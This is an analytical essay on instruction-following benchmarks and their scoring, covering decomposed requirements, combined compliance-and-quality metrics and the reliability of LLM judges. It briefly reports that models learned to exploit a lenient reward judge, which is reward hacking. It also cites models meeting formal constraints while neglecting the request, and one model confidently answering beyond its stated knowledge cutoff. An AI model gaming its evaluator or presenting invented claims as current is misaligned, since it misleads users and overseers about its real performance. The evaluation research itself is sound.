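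Wrong answers are the weakest support for the premise, because they may be failures of knowledge. A model that credits the first ice rink to Thomas Edison has understood the question and tried to answer it. He et al. take a similar view, even though their benchmark is broader than IFEval. They avoided prompts that overlap with other abilities, such as factual accuracy, to concentrate on instruction following. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain "config" or "No. 0 1 2 3 4", because these models hardly attempted the task.

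One could also reject the premise by defining "instruction following" as meeting constraints and nothing else. The score would then measure instruction following by definition, but a high score would no longer be a reason to expect a model to do what its users ask.

The third premise is about how models behave, so it needs evidence. DeepSeek's five numbers show that an answer from a leading model can pass the check without giving the user what they need. Pyatkin and colleagues compared constraint compliance with fulfilment of the request over many answers. They had GPT-4.1 rate how well models' IFBench answers fulfilled the requests with the constraints removed. Among the four existing models they analysed, constraint accuracy and the ratings agreed best for Tülu 3 70B. The correlation was most negative for Qwen2.5 72B, which they took as a sign that the model focuses on the constraints at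 the expense of the request.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (Han and Huang, 2026) compares five methods for choosing the most useful tenth of a training set. Han and Huang trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two datasets, using either all of the data or a tenth chosen by one of the methods. An LLM judge then compared the answers of each model trained on a tenth with those of the same model trained on all the data. In all 20 comparisons, the model trained on a tenth won more often than it lost, but the model trained on all the data scored higher on IFEval.

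Mistral 7B trained on Han and Huang's own selection from the WizardLM dataset beat the version trained on all the data in the judge's comparisons, with wins exceeding losses by 31% of the prompts. However, its average IFEval score was lower, at 48.4% against 50.9%. Someone choosing between the two versions by IFEval would pick the one that did worse in the judge's comparisons.

Han and Huang write that the gains in answer quality "do not carry over" to IFEval, and they conclude that instruction following depends more on the amount of training data than on its quality. Their results fit equally well with the narrower conclusion that constraint satisfaction depends on the amount of data. The experiment is also limited as evidence for the premise, because it compares models on different sets of prompts and so can't show that any particular answer was compliant but poor. The judge may also have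 been biased. But the experiment does show that improving answer quality and constraint satisfaction can require different training choices.

If following an instruction requires both meeting the constraints and fulfilling the request, then the share of prompts a model passes is an upper limit on the share it fully follows, apart from verifier errors. A prompt-level accuracy of 83%, for example, means that the model fell short on at least 17% of the prompts. Some of its answers to the other 83% may be poor, and the score doesn't show how many. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't follow instructions reliably, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it does.

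### The case for checking constraints alone

Defenders of IFEval can reply that it was never meant to do more. Zhou and colleagues say that they focus on "verifiable instructions", which they define by whether a program can check compliance. On this reading, the benchmark does what it was designed to do, and readers are wrong to expect more. However, Zhou and colleagues also state a broader aim, which is to use these instructions to evaluate "the instruction following ability of LLMs".

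Later users have mostly kept the broader label, so a careful definition in the original paper does little good. NVIDIA and Qwen list IFBench in their results tables as the measure of instruction following. Han and Huang draw their conclusion about "instruction-following ability" from IFEval, though earlier in the same paper they use that term for how well a model predicts the reference answers in a dataset.

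A stronger defence is that programs check constraints reliably. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* runs IFEval with the public leaderboard's settings, which remove random choice from the model's output, so others can repeat the test and expect nearly the same result. LLM judges are less reliable, even on constraints. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) reports that an LLM judge used to supply training rewards often failed to detect false responses, and that models learned to exploit this. This is a good reason to have a program check word counts and banned letters, but it doesn't justify ignoring whether the response fulfils the request, which the program can't assess.

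The most practical defence of these benchmarks is that others already measure answer quality, so each can measure one thing well. RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes this division. In 2024, the developers of Tülu 3 used IFEval for instruction following, MMLU for knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics, among other tests. For open-ended answers, the lecture names MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena as the standard choices. A buyer who looks at all of these results learns much more about a model than from IFEval alone.

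Separate benchmarks for quality and constraints use different prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation scored 9.33 when the question came without a constraint, so a quality benchmark made up of such questions would count it as a success. A constraint benchmark would also count "No. 0 1 2 3 4" as a success. Both results would be correct, but neither would show that the model answered badly when it had to answer the question and follow the constraint at the same time.

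Separate scores for compliance and quality do not determine how many answers achieve both, even when the scores cover the same answers. If 80 of a model's 100 answers meet their constraints and 80 are good answers to the request, between 60 and 80 are both compliant and good, depending on whether the failures fall on the same prompts. If the two scores come from different prompts, even the lower limit of 60 no longer holds, because quality measured without constraints is weak evidence of quality with them.

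Rating the quality of each constrained answer would close this gap if the rating reflects what is missing. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this with one model and one judge. The judge found a loss of 23% when it saw the constrained and unconstrained answers side by side, but only 3.5% when it rated each answer separately. The side-by-side figure may overstate the harm, since a short answer looks worse next to a long one. But a judge that sees only the short answer has to work out what a fuller one would have contained, and an overall rating doesn't require it to check each part of the request.

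## Benchmarks that split an instruction into requirements

A benchmark can make a judge check each part of a request by listing the parts in advance as yes-or-no questions, called decomposed requirements. A list might include both "Does the answer name the builder of the first ice rink?" and "Does the answer have fewer than 487 words?" The questions can concern meaning as well as form because a person or an LLM judge answers them, rather than a word counter. Whether the list exposes a compliant but poor answer depends on which questions it includes, how much each one counts and how well the judge answers them.

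### InFoBench

*INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 questions. An expert in the subject wrote each instruction and its questions, and a second expert checked them. One short instruction is to make a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews. Its three questions are whether the text is a questionnaire, suits hotel guests and would help them write reviews. All three are about the request, and a program could not answer any of them.

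A longer instruction calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each review must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow the last one. The eight questions for this instruction cover both form, such as whether each review is one sentence long, and content, such as whether the text includes hotel reviews at all and whether the summary captures their main points. Small deviations count as failures, so a single review of two sentences earns a "no" on length. The correct answer is also "no" when the text contains nothing relevant to the question, so a response without any reviews would fail most of the eight questions.

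The score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR). If instruction i has m(i) requirements, and r(i, j) is 1 when the answer meets requirement j and 0 when it doesn't, then:

DRFR = (sum of all r(i, j)) ÷ (sum of all m(i))

This is the same calculation as IFEval's instruction-level accuracy, with a judge's replies in place of a program's verdicts.

Qin and colleagues compared the method's yes-or-no questions with ordinary ratings from 1 to 5. Three experts scored five models' answers to 50 instructions in both ways. The researchers then checked which of two models each expert had scored higher, and measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.284 for the ratings and 0.532 for the yes-or-no questions. The difference is large, though some of it may come from reading the answers a second time,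 because the experts always gave the ratings first.

The researchers then tried cheaper judges on the same 50 instructions. GPT-4's replies matched the expert majority 89% of the time, compared with 84% for paid crowd workers. The experts' work cost $1,416 and took 24 hours, while GPT-4's cost $19.40 and took one hour. Most later benchmarks of this type also use an LLM judge.

In early 2024, GPT-4 met 89.4% of the requirements on the full benchmark, GPT-3.5 met 86.7%, and the weakest of the six models, Vicuna 13B, met 78.4%. All six did best on requirements about content and style and worst on those about numbers and language, such as word counts and grammatical rules.

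### Adding up the replies

Other benchmarks combine the replies differently. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, began with a plain request and added one constraint at a time, up to five. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1 and for five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2. The benchmark has 820 instructions of this kind. At a level with n constraints and m instructions, two of its scores are:

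hard satisfaction rate (HSR) = (number of answers that meet all n constraints) ÷ m

soft satisfaction rate (SSR) = (number of constraints met) ÷ (m × n)

GPT-4's hard rate fell from 84.7% at level 1 to 61.9% at level 5, while its soft rate fell only to 72.3%. A third score, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), counts the levels a model passes before its first failure. If a model passes levels 1 and 2 of an instruction, fails level 3 and passes levels 4 and 5, it scores 2. GPT-4 averaged 3.3 levels and GPT-3.5 averaged 2.9. This score can heavily penalize a single early failure, even though a model that fails one level may pass the next. When GPT-4 failed a level, it failed the later ones only 42% of the time.

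*CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,000 Chinese instructions with an average of 4.24 constraints each. Its constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the share of each instruction's constraints that the response meets, averaged over the instructions. Its instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of instructions for which the response meets every constraint, like IFEval's prompt-level accuracy.

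Pooling requirements across prompts can give a different score from averaging over prompts. Suppose a test has two prompts, and a model meets both requirements of prompt A and four of the eight requirements of prompt B. Pooling gives a score of 60%, because the model met six of the ten requirements, while averaging the prompt scores of 100% and 50% gives 75%.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
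| Pool all requirements (DRFR) | (2 + 4) ÷ (2 + 8) | 60% |
| Average the prompts' rates (CSR) | (100% + 50%) ÷ 2 | 75% |
| All or nothing (ISR) | 1 prompt of 2 | 50% |

DRFR is lower than the average here because prompt B has more requirements and so counts for more. The same thing happens in InFoBench, where the harder half of the instructions accounts for 69% of the questions. In FollowBench, the two methods give the same result because all instructions at a given level have the same number of constraints.

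Even researchers can misread these scores. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, on which GPT-4 scored a DRFR of 0.800, meaning it failed 20% of the questions. The paper says instead that GPT-4 "still fails to complete 20% of complex instructions". Since an instruction has 4.6 questions on average, the share of instructions with at least one failure was probably much higher.

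Zhang and colleagues added a compromise between partial credit and all or nothing. Their priority satisfaction rate (PSR) divides the requirements of each instruction into primary and secondary ones. An answer that misses any primary requirement scores zero. If it meets them all, and A is the share of secondary requirements it meets, then:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × A

The instruction counts as satisfied if the score is above 0.8, so A must be above 0.6. With five secondary requirements, an answer must therefore meet at least four. The researchers chose the threshold based on how satisfied users said they were with sample answers. DeepSeek-R1, the best model they tested, had a CSR of 90.8%, a PSR of 78.3% and an ISR of 69.9%. All three figures come from the same answers, so the gap of about 21 percentage points between CSR and ISR is entirely due to how they combine the results for individual requirements.

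### The request as one of the questions

FollowBench doesn't include the original request among the requirements it checks. When a program can't check the answer, an LLM judge receives the original request and each later version of it, identifies the added constraints and replies "yes" or "no" for each one, but it isn't instructed to assess the original request. For example, a model that answers the level 2 film prompt with a single Chinese film from 1985 meets both added constraints, although the user wanted five films.

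The omission matters less for constraints that an answer can meet only by at least partly addressing the request. An answer can't satisfy "Chinese films released before 1990" without naming at least one film. FollowBench also has constraints on the user's situation, for example that a person who wants to be more productive at home has a small child, and an answer can't suit that situation without giving advice. Format constraints don't depend on the topic. One of the benchmark's sample requests is to explain why the moon is visible during the day, in a table with the columns "Reason" and "Explanation" and at most 20 words per explanation, but a table about anything could meet those format constraints.

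Suppose the user also wants at least three rows. The instruction then has four formal requirements: a table, the column names, the number of rows and the word limit. The fifth requirement is to explain why the moon is visible by day. A model returns a table about the causes of tides, which meets the four formal requirements but fails the fifth. The table below gives this response's score under different rules.

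| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the added constraints count | 4 of 4, or 100% |
| Ratio, with the request as a fifth requirement | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| All or nothing, with the request included | 0 |
| Priority rule, with the request as primary | 0 |
| Priority rule, with one formal requirement as primary and the request as secondary | 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.875, so the answer passes |

Putting the request on the list lowers the score from 100% to 80%, which would still look respectable for an answer that is useless to the user. The penalty shrinks as the list gets longer. The harder instructions in InFoBench have 6.3 questions on average, so a single question about the request would be worth about 16% of the marks. InFoBench's penalty is often larger than that because several of its questions tend to concern the request, as in the hotel examples. But the number of such questions depends on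 how the experts divided up the instruction, not on how much each part matters to the user.

The priority rule could solve this problem if whoever writes the list marks the request as primary. If they mark it as secondary, the answer about tides passes outright and scores higher than it would under a simple ratio.

ComplexBench has a separate category for whether a response fulfils the request. Wen and colleagues sort the benchmark's 5,306 questions, which cover 1,150 instructions, into four types: lexical, format, semantic and "Utility". Utility includes helpfulness, which they define as whether the text completes the basic task, regardless of the other constraints. It also covers factuality, consistency, faithfulness to the instruction and use of the right language. Helpfulness and factuality account for a large share of the questions because Wen and colleagues regard them as basic requirements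 of a good answer. With these categories, researchers can report how often models did the task separately from how often they followed the format. The 15 models tested generally did better on semantic and Utility questions than on format and lexical ones.

ComplexBench also has a dependency rule, under which some requirements count only if others are met. It applies to two kinds of instruction. In a "chain", the model must complete several tasks in order, such as giving the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its influence. In a "selection", the model must choose the right branch, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. Questions about a later task depend on the earlier ones, and questions about a branch depend on the choice of the correct branch. If Dep(q) is the set of questions that question q depends on, then:

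adjusted r(q) = r(q) × (product of r(p) for every p in Dep(q))

If any question in Dep(q) is answered "no", the answer to q also becomes "no". An elegant description of the *Mona Lisa* in the wrong language therefore gets no credit for meeting the constraints of the wrong branch.

Wen and colleagues use the rule only for chains and selections. When an instruction lists constraints that must all hold together, as the moon prompt does, the questions are independent. The table about tides would fail the question about helpfulness but pass the questions about format, so its DRFR would still be 80%. If every formal requirement depended on helpfulness, the table would score zero under the rule.

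### Rubrics in AdvancedIF and ComplexIF

Newer benchmarks call the list of questions a rubric and usually count a task as passed only if the answer satisfies every item. AdvancedIF, a 2025 benchmark that Meta built with Surge AI, consists of prompts and yes-or-no criteria, all written by people. The prompts include long conversations and system prompts, which are standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message. An LLM judge checks answers against the criteria, which He and colleagues also use as rewards in training.

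ComplexIF has a rubric split based on AdvancedIF. Xu and colleagues took 600 of AdvancedIF's prompts and had Claude Opus 4.6 write new tasks with the same structure on other topics. The result is 1,471 tasks with 10,003 rubric items, or about seven per task. Programs check about a fifth of the items, such as whether the answer contains an emoji, and LLM judges check the rest.

The table shows the results for five of the 14 models, next to their results on ComplexIF's verifiable split, where programs check constraints from IFBench. The rubric scores are averages over three judges.

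| Model | Rubric items met | Rubric tasks passed | Verifiable tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 76.5% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% | 72.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.0% | 65.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.8% | 60.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 87.0% | 53.0% | 14.8% |

On individual items, Claude Opus 4.6 is only 7.5 percentage points ahead of Qwen3.5 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. On whole tasks it is 23.5 points ahead, because a few missed items cause many tasks to fail. On average, the models passed 75.7% of the tasks with at most three items, but only 28.3% of those with 15 or more.

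Across all 14 models, the answers met 90.6% of rubric items but only 37.5% of the verifiable constraints. InFoBench and ComplexBench showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Models seem to miss precise formal constraints more often than they neglect what the user wants to know. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because IFBench's constraints are deliberately hard.

Claude Opus 4.6 had some advantages on the rubric split. It wrote the tasks and the rubrics, and Xu and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of Claude Opus 4.6's answers satisfied the whole rubric. It was also one of the three judges, and the most lenient for 12 of the 14 models. It leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.0 points when it is the judge and by 1.6 points when GPT-5.5 is. It comes first under all three judges, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

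In one sample task, the system prompt tells the model to play "Pixel", a cheerful social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who admits this when users ask about later trends. The user asks for the hashtags that are popular "right now in June 2024". Gemini 3.1 Pro replied with what it called the latest playbook. It satisfied five of the six rubric items, including a suitable tone, an emoji and helpful general advice, but failed the one about admitting the limits of its knowledge. The answer scores 83% by ratio and zero by the all-or-nothing rule.

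A program checking a list of formal constraints could not have found this failure. But the rubric has no item on whether the claims about June 2024 are true. Without the item on honesty, a confident and possibly invented answer would have passed the whole rubric.

### How often judges get single requirements wrong

Early results for LLM judges were encouraging. Qin and colleagues found 89% accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues reported that their judge agreed with the majority of three experts in 88 of 100 cases. Wen and colleagues reported 87.8% agreement on ComplexBench's questions. When they used programs to settle questions about counts and keywords, instead of relying on the judge's own replies, agreement with people on those questions rose from 82.0% to 95.4%.

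In all of these studies, separate questions worked better than one overall rating. Agreement with the experts fell to 67% when Jiang and colleagues used a standard prompt to rate an answer's quality from 0 to 10 and counted scores above 5 as passes. For CFBench, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three experts on 100 answers and found a kappa of 0.77 for the priority rule and 0.60 for direct scoring.

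However, accuracy overstates how good a judge is when most requirements are met. A judge that replied "yes" to every question would be right on about 90% of ComplexIF's rubric items without ever finding a poor answer. When Xu and colleagues had their three judges score the same answers, any two agreed on 93% to 95% of the items that went to a judge, but kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64. A model's pass rate varied by seven points on average depending on the judge, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

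*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges. People labeled whether each of 6,011 answers to 842 instructions met each constraint. The benchmark compares the judges' verdicts with these labels, separately for constraints that the answer met and constraints that it violated. For violated constraints, the F1 score is high only if a judge finds most of the real violations and most of the violations it reports are real. The table also gives the correlation between the judge's ranking of several answers and the correct ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

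| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

All the judges are good at recognising when an answer meets a constraint, but much worse at identifying violations. Missed violations are the more harmful error here, because a compliant but poor answer passes when the judge wrongly replies "yes" to the question about the request. Even a second group of people reached only 0.744 on violations, which suggests that some cases are disputable. Newer models may be better judges than Gemini 3 Pro, but the study found that stronger models' answers are harder to judge.

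The judges did best on numerical and format constraints, which programs can mostly check. They did worst on style and on constraints that depend on a situation, such as playing a role, and benchmarks need a judge for both.

Small error rates also matter more under an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose an answer meets all six items of a rubric, and the judge has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each item, independently of the others. The answer then has a 0.97^6, or about 83%, chance of passing, so the judge fails about one perfect answer in six. A ratio is less sensitive to such errors, but it gives the table about tides 80%. Benchmark designers can reduce the errors by having a judge vote several times. With five votes, the ranking correlation of GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, rose from 0.42 to 0.48. Letting the model reason first made a bigger difference, since the correlation was only 0.28 without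 reasoning.

Splitting the instruction still helps these judges. Gemini 3 Flash's ranking correlation was 0.57 when it checked constraints one by one and 0.51 when it compared whole answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 0.40 and 0.29.

### Presence and correctness

An answer can pass every item of a rubric, including those about the request, and still be wrong. In the flower shop problem from IF-RLVR's training examples, the best price cut is 19.6 yuan, but an answer recommending a cut of any size would pass the item "Does the answer recommend a price cut?" The item "Does the answer recommend a cut of 19.6 yuan?" would catch a wrong number, but it contains the correct answer, so someone has to solve the problem before writing it.

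Most of these benchmarks aren't designed to test correctness. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they left out truthfulness and looked mainly at the explicit intentions in each instruction. AdvancedIF also mostly avoids testing correctness. CFBench comes closer, since its annotators prepared an ideal answer for every instruction. But the judge, GPT-4o, is given only the instruction, the model's answer and the checklist, so the ideal answer affects the judgment only if its content is in the checklist.

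ComplexBench includes questions about factuality, which leaves the judge to decide what is true. These studies provide little evidence of how well LLM judges do this on difficult subjects. Wen and colleagues removed instructions that needed highly specialised knowledge from IF-RewardBench, so its error rates apply to material that college students could assess.

A model can also meet every requirement with an answer too thin to be useful. In reply to the instruction about hotel reviews, it could write "CUSTOMER 1: Good hotel." and four more lines like it, then "CUSTOMER 6: Bad hotel." and four more like that, and finish with "Half of the guests liked the hotel. The other half did not." This text has five positive and five negative reviews, each one sentence long and correctly labeled, and an accurate two-sentence summary. A literal-minded judge would answer "yes" to all eight questions, yet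 few users would want these reviews. A question about whether the reviews are informative could prevent this, but InFoBench's creators avoided such questions in the harder half of the benchmark. They had found words like "helpful" in many of the easier instructions and considered them too subjective. Choosing questions that people can answer consistently can therefore leave out part of what makes an answer good.

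An experiment for ComplexBench gives a rough idea of how closely decomposed scores track human judgments of quality. Annotators judged 500 pairs of answers, deciding which was better or whether they were equally good. DRFR matched their verdicts for 61.4% of the pairs with the dependency rule and 57.4% without it. An LLM judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10 matched for only 51.2%. Splitting the instruction brought the scores closer to people's preferences, but even with the dependency rule, they differed for almost two pairs in five.

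## Metrics that combine compliance with answer quality

Evaluators can score each answer twice, once for constraint satisfaction and once for answer quality, instead of splitting the instruction into a list of questions. A joint metric depends on both scores for the same answer. Two separate averages can't replace it, because they only give a minimum and maximum for how many answers are both compliant and good.

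Suppose that 80% of a model's answers comply with their constraints and 70% are good answers to the request. Call these shares C and Q, and let B be the share of answers that are both compliant and good. B can't be larger than C or Q, so it is at most 70%. It is smallest when no answer fails on both counts. In that case, 20% of the answers fail only on compliance and another 30% fail only on quality, which leaves 50%. In general:

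max(0, C + Q − 1) ≤ B ≤ min(C, Q)

The share of compliant but poor answers is C − B, which therefore has these limits:

max(0, C − Q) ≤ C − B ≤ min(C, 1 − Q)

In the example, between 10% and 30% of the answers are compliant but poor. The table shows two imaginary models at these extremes, with 100 answers each.

| Answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant and good | 50 | 70 |
| Compliant but poor | 30 | 10 |
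| Good but not compliant | 20 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 20 |

Models A and B both score 80% for compliance and 70% for quality, but Model A gives three times as many compliant but poor answers as Model B. If compliance and quality were statistically independent, the share of compliant but poor answers would be 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, but we have no reason to assume independence. Finding the actual share requires scoring each answer for both compliance and quality, then counting the answers that are compliant but poor.

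The gap between the upper and lower limits equals the smallest of C, Q, 1 − C and 1 − Q. Two averages from the same answers therefore give a narrower range when one of them is close to 100%. For example, if 95% of answers comply, the range is at most five percentage points wide.

### A verifier and a judge for the same answer

Pyatkin and colleagues' comparison of constraint accuracy with GPT-4.1's ratings has this design. The verifier checks each answer, and the judge, which sees only the request, rates the same answer from 1 to 10. If v(i) is 1 when answer i meets its constraints and 0 when it doesn't, s(i) is the judge's rating and N is the number of answers, the two scores are:

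constraint satisfaction = (sum of all v(i)) ÷ N

response quality = (sum of all s(i)) ÷ N

Yoon and colleagues extended this method in two ways. For their comparison of leading models, they averaged the ratings of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had each model answer the request with no constraint attached, as a control, and calculated how far quality fell when they added the constraint:

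drop in quality = average rating without the constraint − average rating with it

For DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4", the drop is 9.33 − 2.00, or 7.33 points. The control shows that the model answers the question well when given no other instructions, so the rating of 2 doesn't mean that it didn't know how to answer.

This method gives every answer two scores, but the main results are still two averages per model. Models A and B would have the same compliance score and could have the same average rating. Yoon and colleagues found that models that satisfied more constraints tended to write lower-quality responses, but a trend across models doesn't show which of a model's answers are poor. In principle, the low-rated answers could all be ones that broke their constraints.

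An average rating also doesn't show how the ratings are spread. A model averages 7 if every answer gets a 7, but also if two thirds of its answers get a 10 and the rest get a 1. To count compliant but poor answers, an evaluator has to choose a cutoff, such as a rating of 4, and report how many compliant answers fall below it.

### What the judge's rating measures

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote the judging prompt, and Yoon and colleagues reused it. One of its criteria is depth, which it defines as covering the topic thoroughly and in sufficient detail. An answer under a tight word limit can't do that. The judge isn't shown the limit, so it may give an answer a lower score for being as short as the user asked.

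*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a paper by researchers at Meta and New York University, gives the example of a user who asks for help improving their handwriting in 20 words or fewer. The model replies, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" This complies but contains no advice. A better answer would be "Yes. Practise slowly each day, relax your grip, use lined paper, and copy letters from a style you like," which gives the user something to try in 19 words. Without a limit, the same model wrote 456 words. A judge that rewards depth could give both short answers low ratings, although only the first is poor for an answer within the limit.

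Other constraints make a compliant answer look strange to a judge that isn't shown them. One IFBench constraint requires a French word at regular intervals, another puts each word on a new line, and a third forbids spaces. The answer may be hard to read, but a judge given only the request for a recipe can't tell that the user asked for it to be written that way.

The problem is worst for the two copying constraints that tell the model not to answer the request. If the judge sees only the request, a perfect response to one of these constraints deserves the lowest relevance rating, while a response that disobeys and answers the request could get a 9. If IFBench's prompts were spread evenly over its 58 constraint types, these two would make up about 3% of them, and losing eight points on each of those prompts would lower the average of a model that obeys them by about a quarter of a point.

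The judging prompt is also inconsistent. It tells the judge to consider "how well it conforms to the constraints", although the researchers have removed the constraints that the verifier checks. The judge might ignore this phrase or look for constraints in the request itself.

All of these problems except the stray phrase lower the ratings of answers that comply, so they could produce some negative relationship between compliance and quality even if the models served their users equally well. Averaging three judges doesn't remove the bias, because all three use the same prompt. The control doesn't remove it either, because the unconstrained answer can be long and conventional, and any penalty for brevity or oddness becomes part of the measured drop. But a bias against short answers can't account for "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which would be a bad explanation at any length. The method is better at finding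 such failures than at measuring small differences between models.

Evaluators could show the judge the constraint and ask how well the answer serves the user given that constraint. This would be fairer to short answers, but the judge might then reward compliance itself, making the quality score overlap with the compliance score. Evaluators could also compare answers written under the same constraint.

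### Four outcomes with a reference answer

For questions with a known answer, correctness is a simpler measure of quality. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SciMIF*, added constraints to 2,527 existing problems in chemistry, geography, biology, materials science and physics. The constraints specify, for example, units, decimal places, JSON output or the method of calculation. A language model checked that each added general constraint left the original reference answer valid. Two people then reviewed the prompts, and the team revised 884 of them.

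A separate model, CompassVerifier-32B, compares each response with the reference answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect". It ignores broken constraints unless they change the scientific meaning. Programs check most of the constraints, and GPT-4.1 checks those that need interpretation, such as whether a response covers the required steps. Every response then belongs to one of four groups:

| | All constraints followed | At least one violated |
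|---|---|---|
| Correct | a | b |
| Incorrect | c | d |

Here c counts the compliant but incorrect responses directly, so no bounds are needed. Shen and colleagues also summarize how closely the two outcomes go together, using the phi coefficient (φ) and the Jaccard coefficient (J):

φ = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

J = a ÷ (a + b + c)

Phi is positive when correct responses tend to be compliant, zero when correctness and compliance are unrelated, and negative when the two tend not to occur together. The Jaccard coefficient is the number of responses that are both correct and compliant divided by the number that are at least one of the two. The table applies the formulas, with "good" in place of "correct", to the two imaginary models and to a third case in which compliance and quality are independent.

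| | a | b | c | d | φ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.50 |
| Independent | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Neither coefficient can replace the four counts. Because both averages are high, the Jaccard coefficient here is 0.60 even with no association, and that value could be mistaken for a substantial overlap. Phi can't reach 1 for a model that scores 80% and 70%, since the two groups of answers differ in size. Its maximum is 0.76, which is Model B's value.

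The four-way table treats every violation alike. In one physics problem, the constraints included writing everything in lowercase. The model found the correct range of resistance, 1.9 to 9.9 ohms, but used capital letters for symbols such as R and B, so its response counts as correct but violated. The problem already uses a lowercase r for the internal resistance of the power source, so a fully lowercase response would have had to use one letter for two quantities or rename one of them, and a physicist might prefer the response that broke the rule.

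Reference answers avoid the problems with depth and creativity. A one-line response with the right number is as correct as a page of working, so a response doesn't lose points for obeying a word limit. But reference answers cover only questions with a known answer, such as who built the first ice rink, and not requests for advice or a tiramisu recipe. A response can also match the reference answer even if its explanation teaches the user nothing.

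Even with a reference answer, researchers have to decide which requirements count as quality and which as compliance. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciIF*, scored responses to 334 university-level science problems for correctness and, separately, for constraints such as stating assumptions and checking units. Under their rules, a response with the right number and no units can be correct but non-compliant, though many scientists would say the answer itself is incomplete.

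Su and colleagues also found that judges can differ greatly when their criteria are vague. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash initially gave compliance scores of 68.7% and 88.0%, partly because judges assumed different tolerances, so that one accepted an error of 0.1 and another did not. When the researchers specified what to check and what threshold to apply, the scores moved to 79.1% and 81.4%, and the gap shrank from 19.3 to 2.3 points. A 1-to-10 rating for "helpfulness" has no such threshold, so judges of open-ended quality may well disagree in the same way.

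### Quality among compliant answers

Some researchers set aside the answers that break a constraint and report how many of the others are good:

quality among compliant answers = B ÷ C

Model A scores 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, and Model B scores 87.5%, so this measure separates the two models. Readers of an IFEval or IFBench score would most like to know the remainder, which is the probability that an answer that passed the constraint check is poor. For Model A, it is 37.5%.

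*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tests whether models reach the same conclusions as systematic reviews, which draw on many earlier studies. The only format constraint was that the text in the "Answer" field had to match a permitted answer exactly, apart from capitalization. On average, 58.1% of the validly formatted answers were correct. A format check alone would also have passed the 41.9% that were incorrect.

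This measure leaves out how often a model complies. If Model C complies on only 20 of 100 prompts and 18 of those answers are good, it scores 90%, slightly more than Model B. But its users get only 18 answers that are both compliant and good, compared with 70 from Model B. The measure is undefined for a model that never complies. In the systematic review study, the medical model OpenBioLLM 8B never produced a valid answer, while two versions of Llama 3.3 70B always did.

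Two models' compliant answers also come from different prompts. If Model C complies only when the request is easy, its 90% partly reflects how easy those requests were. Reporting C alongside the measure solves the first problem, because multiplying the two gives B, but solving the second requires comparing the models on prompts where both complied.

### A win rate with automatic losses

Another design compares each answer with a rival answer and treats a broken constraint as an automatic loss. It grew out of LLM judges' known tendency to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with another model's, corrects for this tendency statistically. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), the correction estimates how much length and quality each affect the judge's choices, then calculates the win rate as if both answers were equally long.

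The Meta and New York University researchers showed that answer length can still affect the corrected score. When they instructed one model to write shorter or longer answers, its corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29%. They argued that the right length often depends on the user's situation, so a benchmark should specify the length.

Their version of AlpacaEval has 802 prompts. For each one, they collected the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave to the original prompt. The shortest of the three became the rival answer, and its word count became the limit. A model under test sees the prompt with an instruction to answer in that many words or fewer. If its answer is too long, it loses. Otherwise, GPT-4 compares the two answers without seeing the limit. With v(i) equal to 1 for an answer within the limit and 0 for a longer one, and w(i) equal to 1 when the judge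 prefers the model's answer and 0 when it doesn't:

win rate = (sum of all v(i) × w(i)) ÷ N

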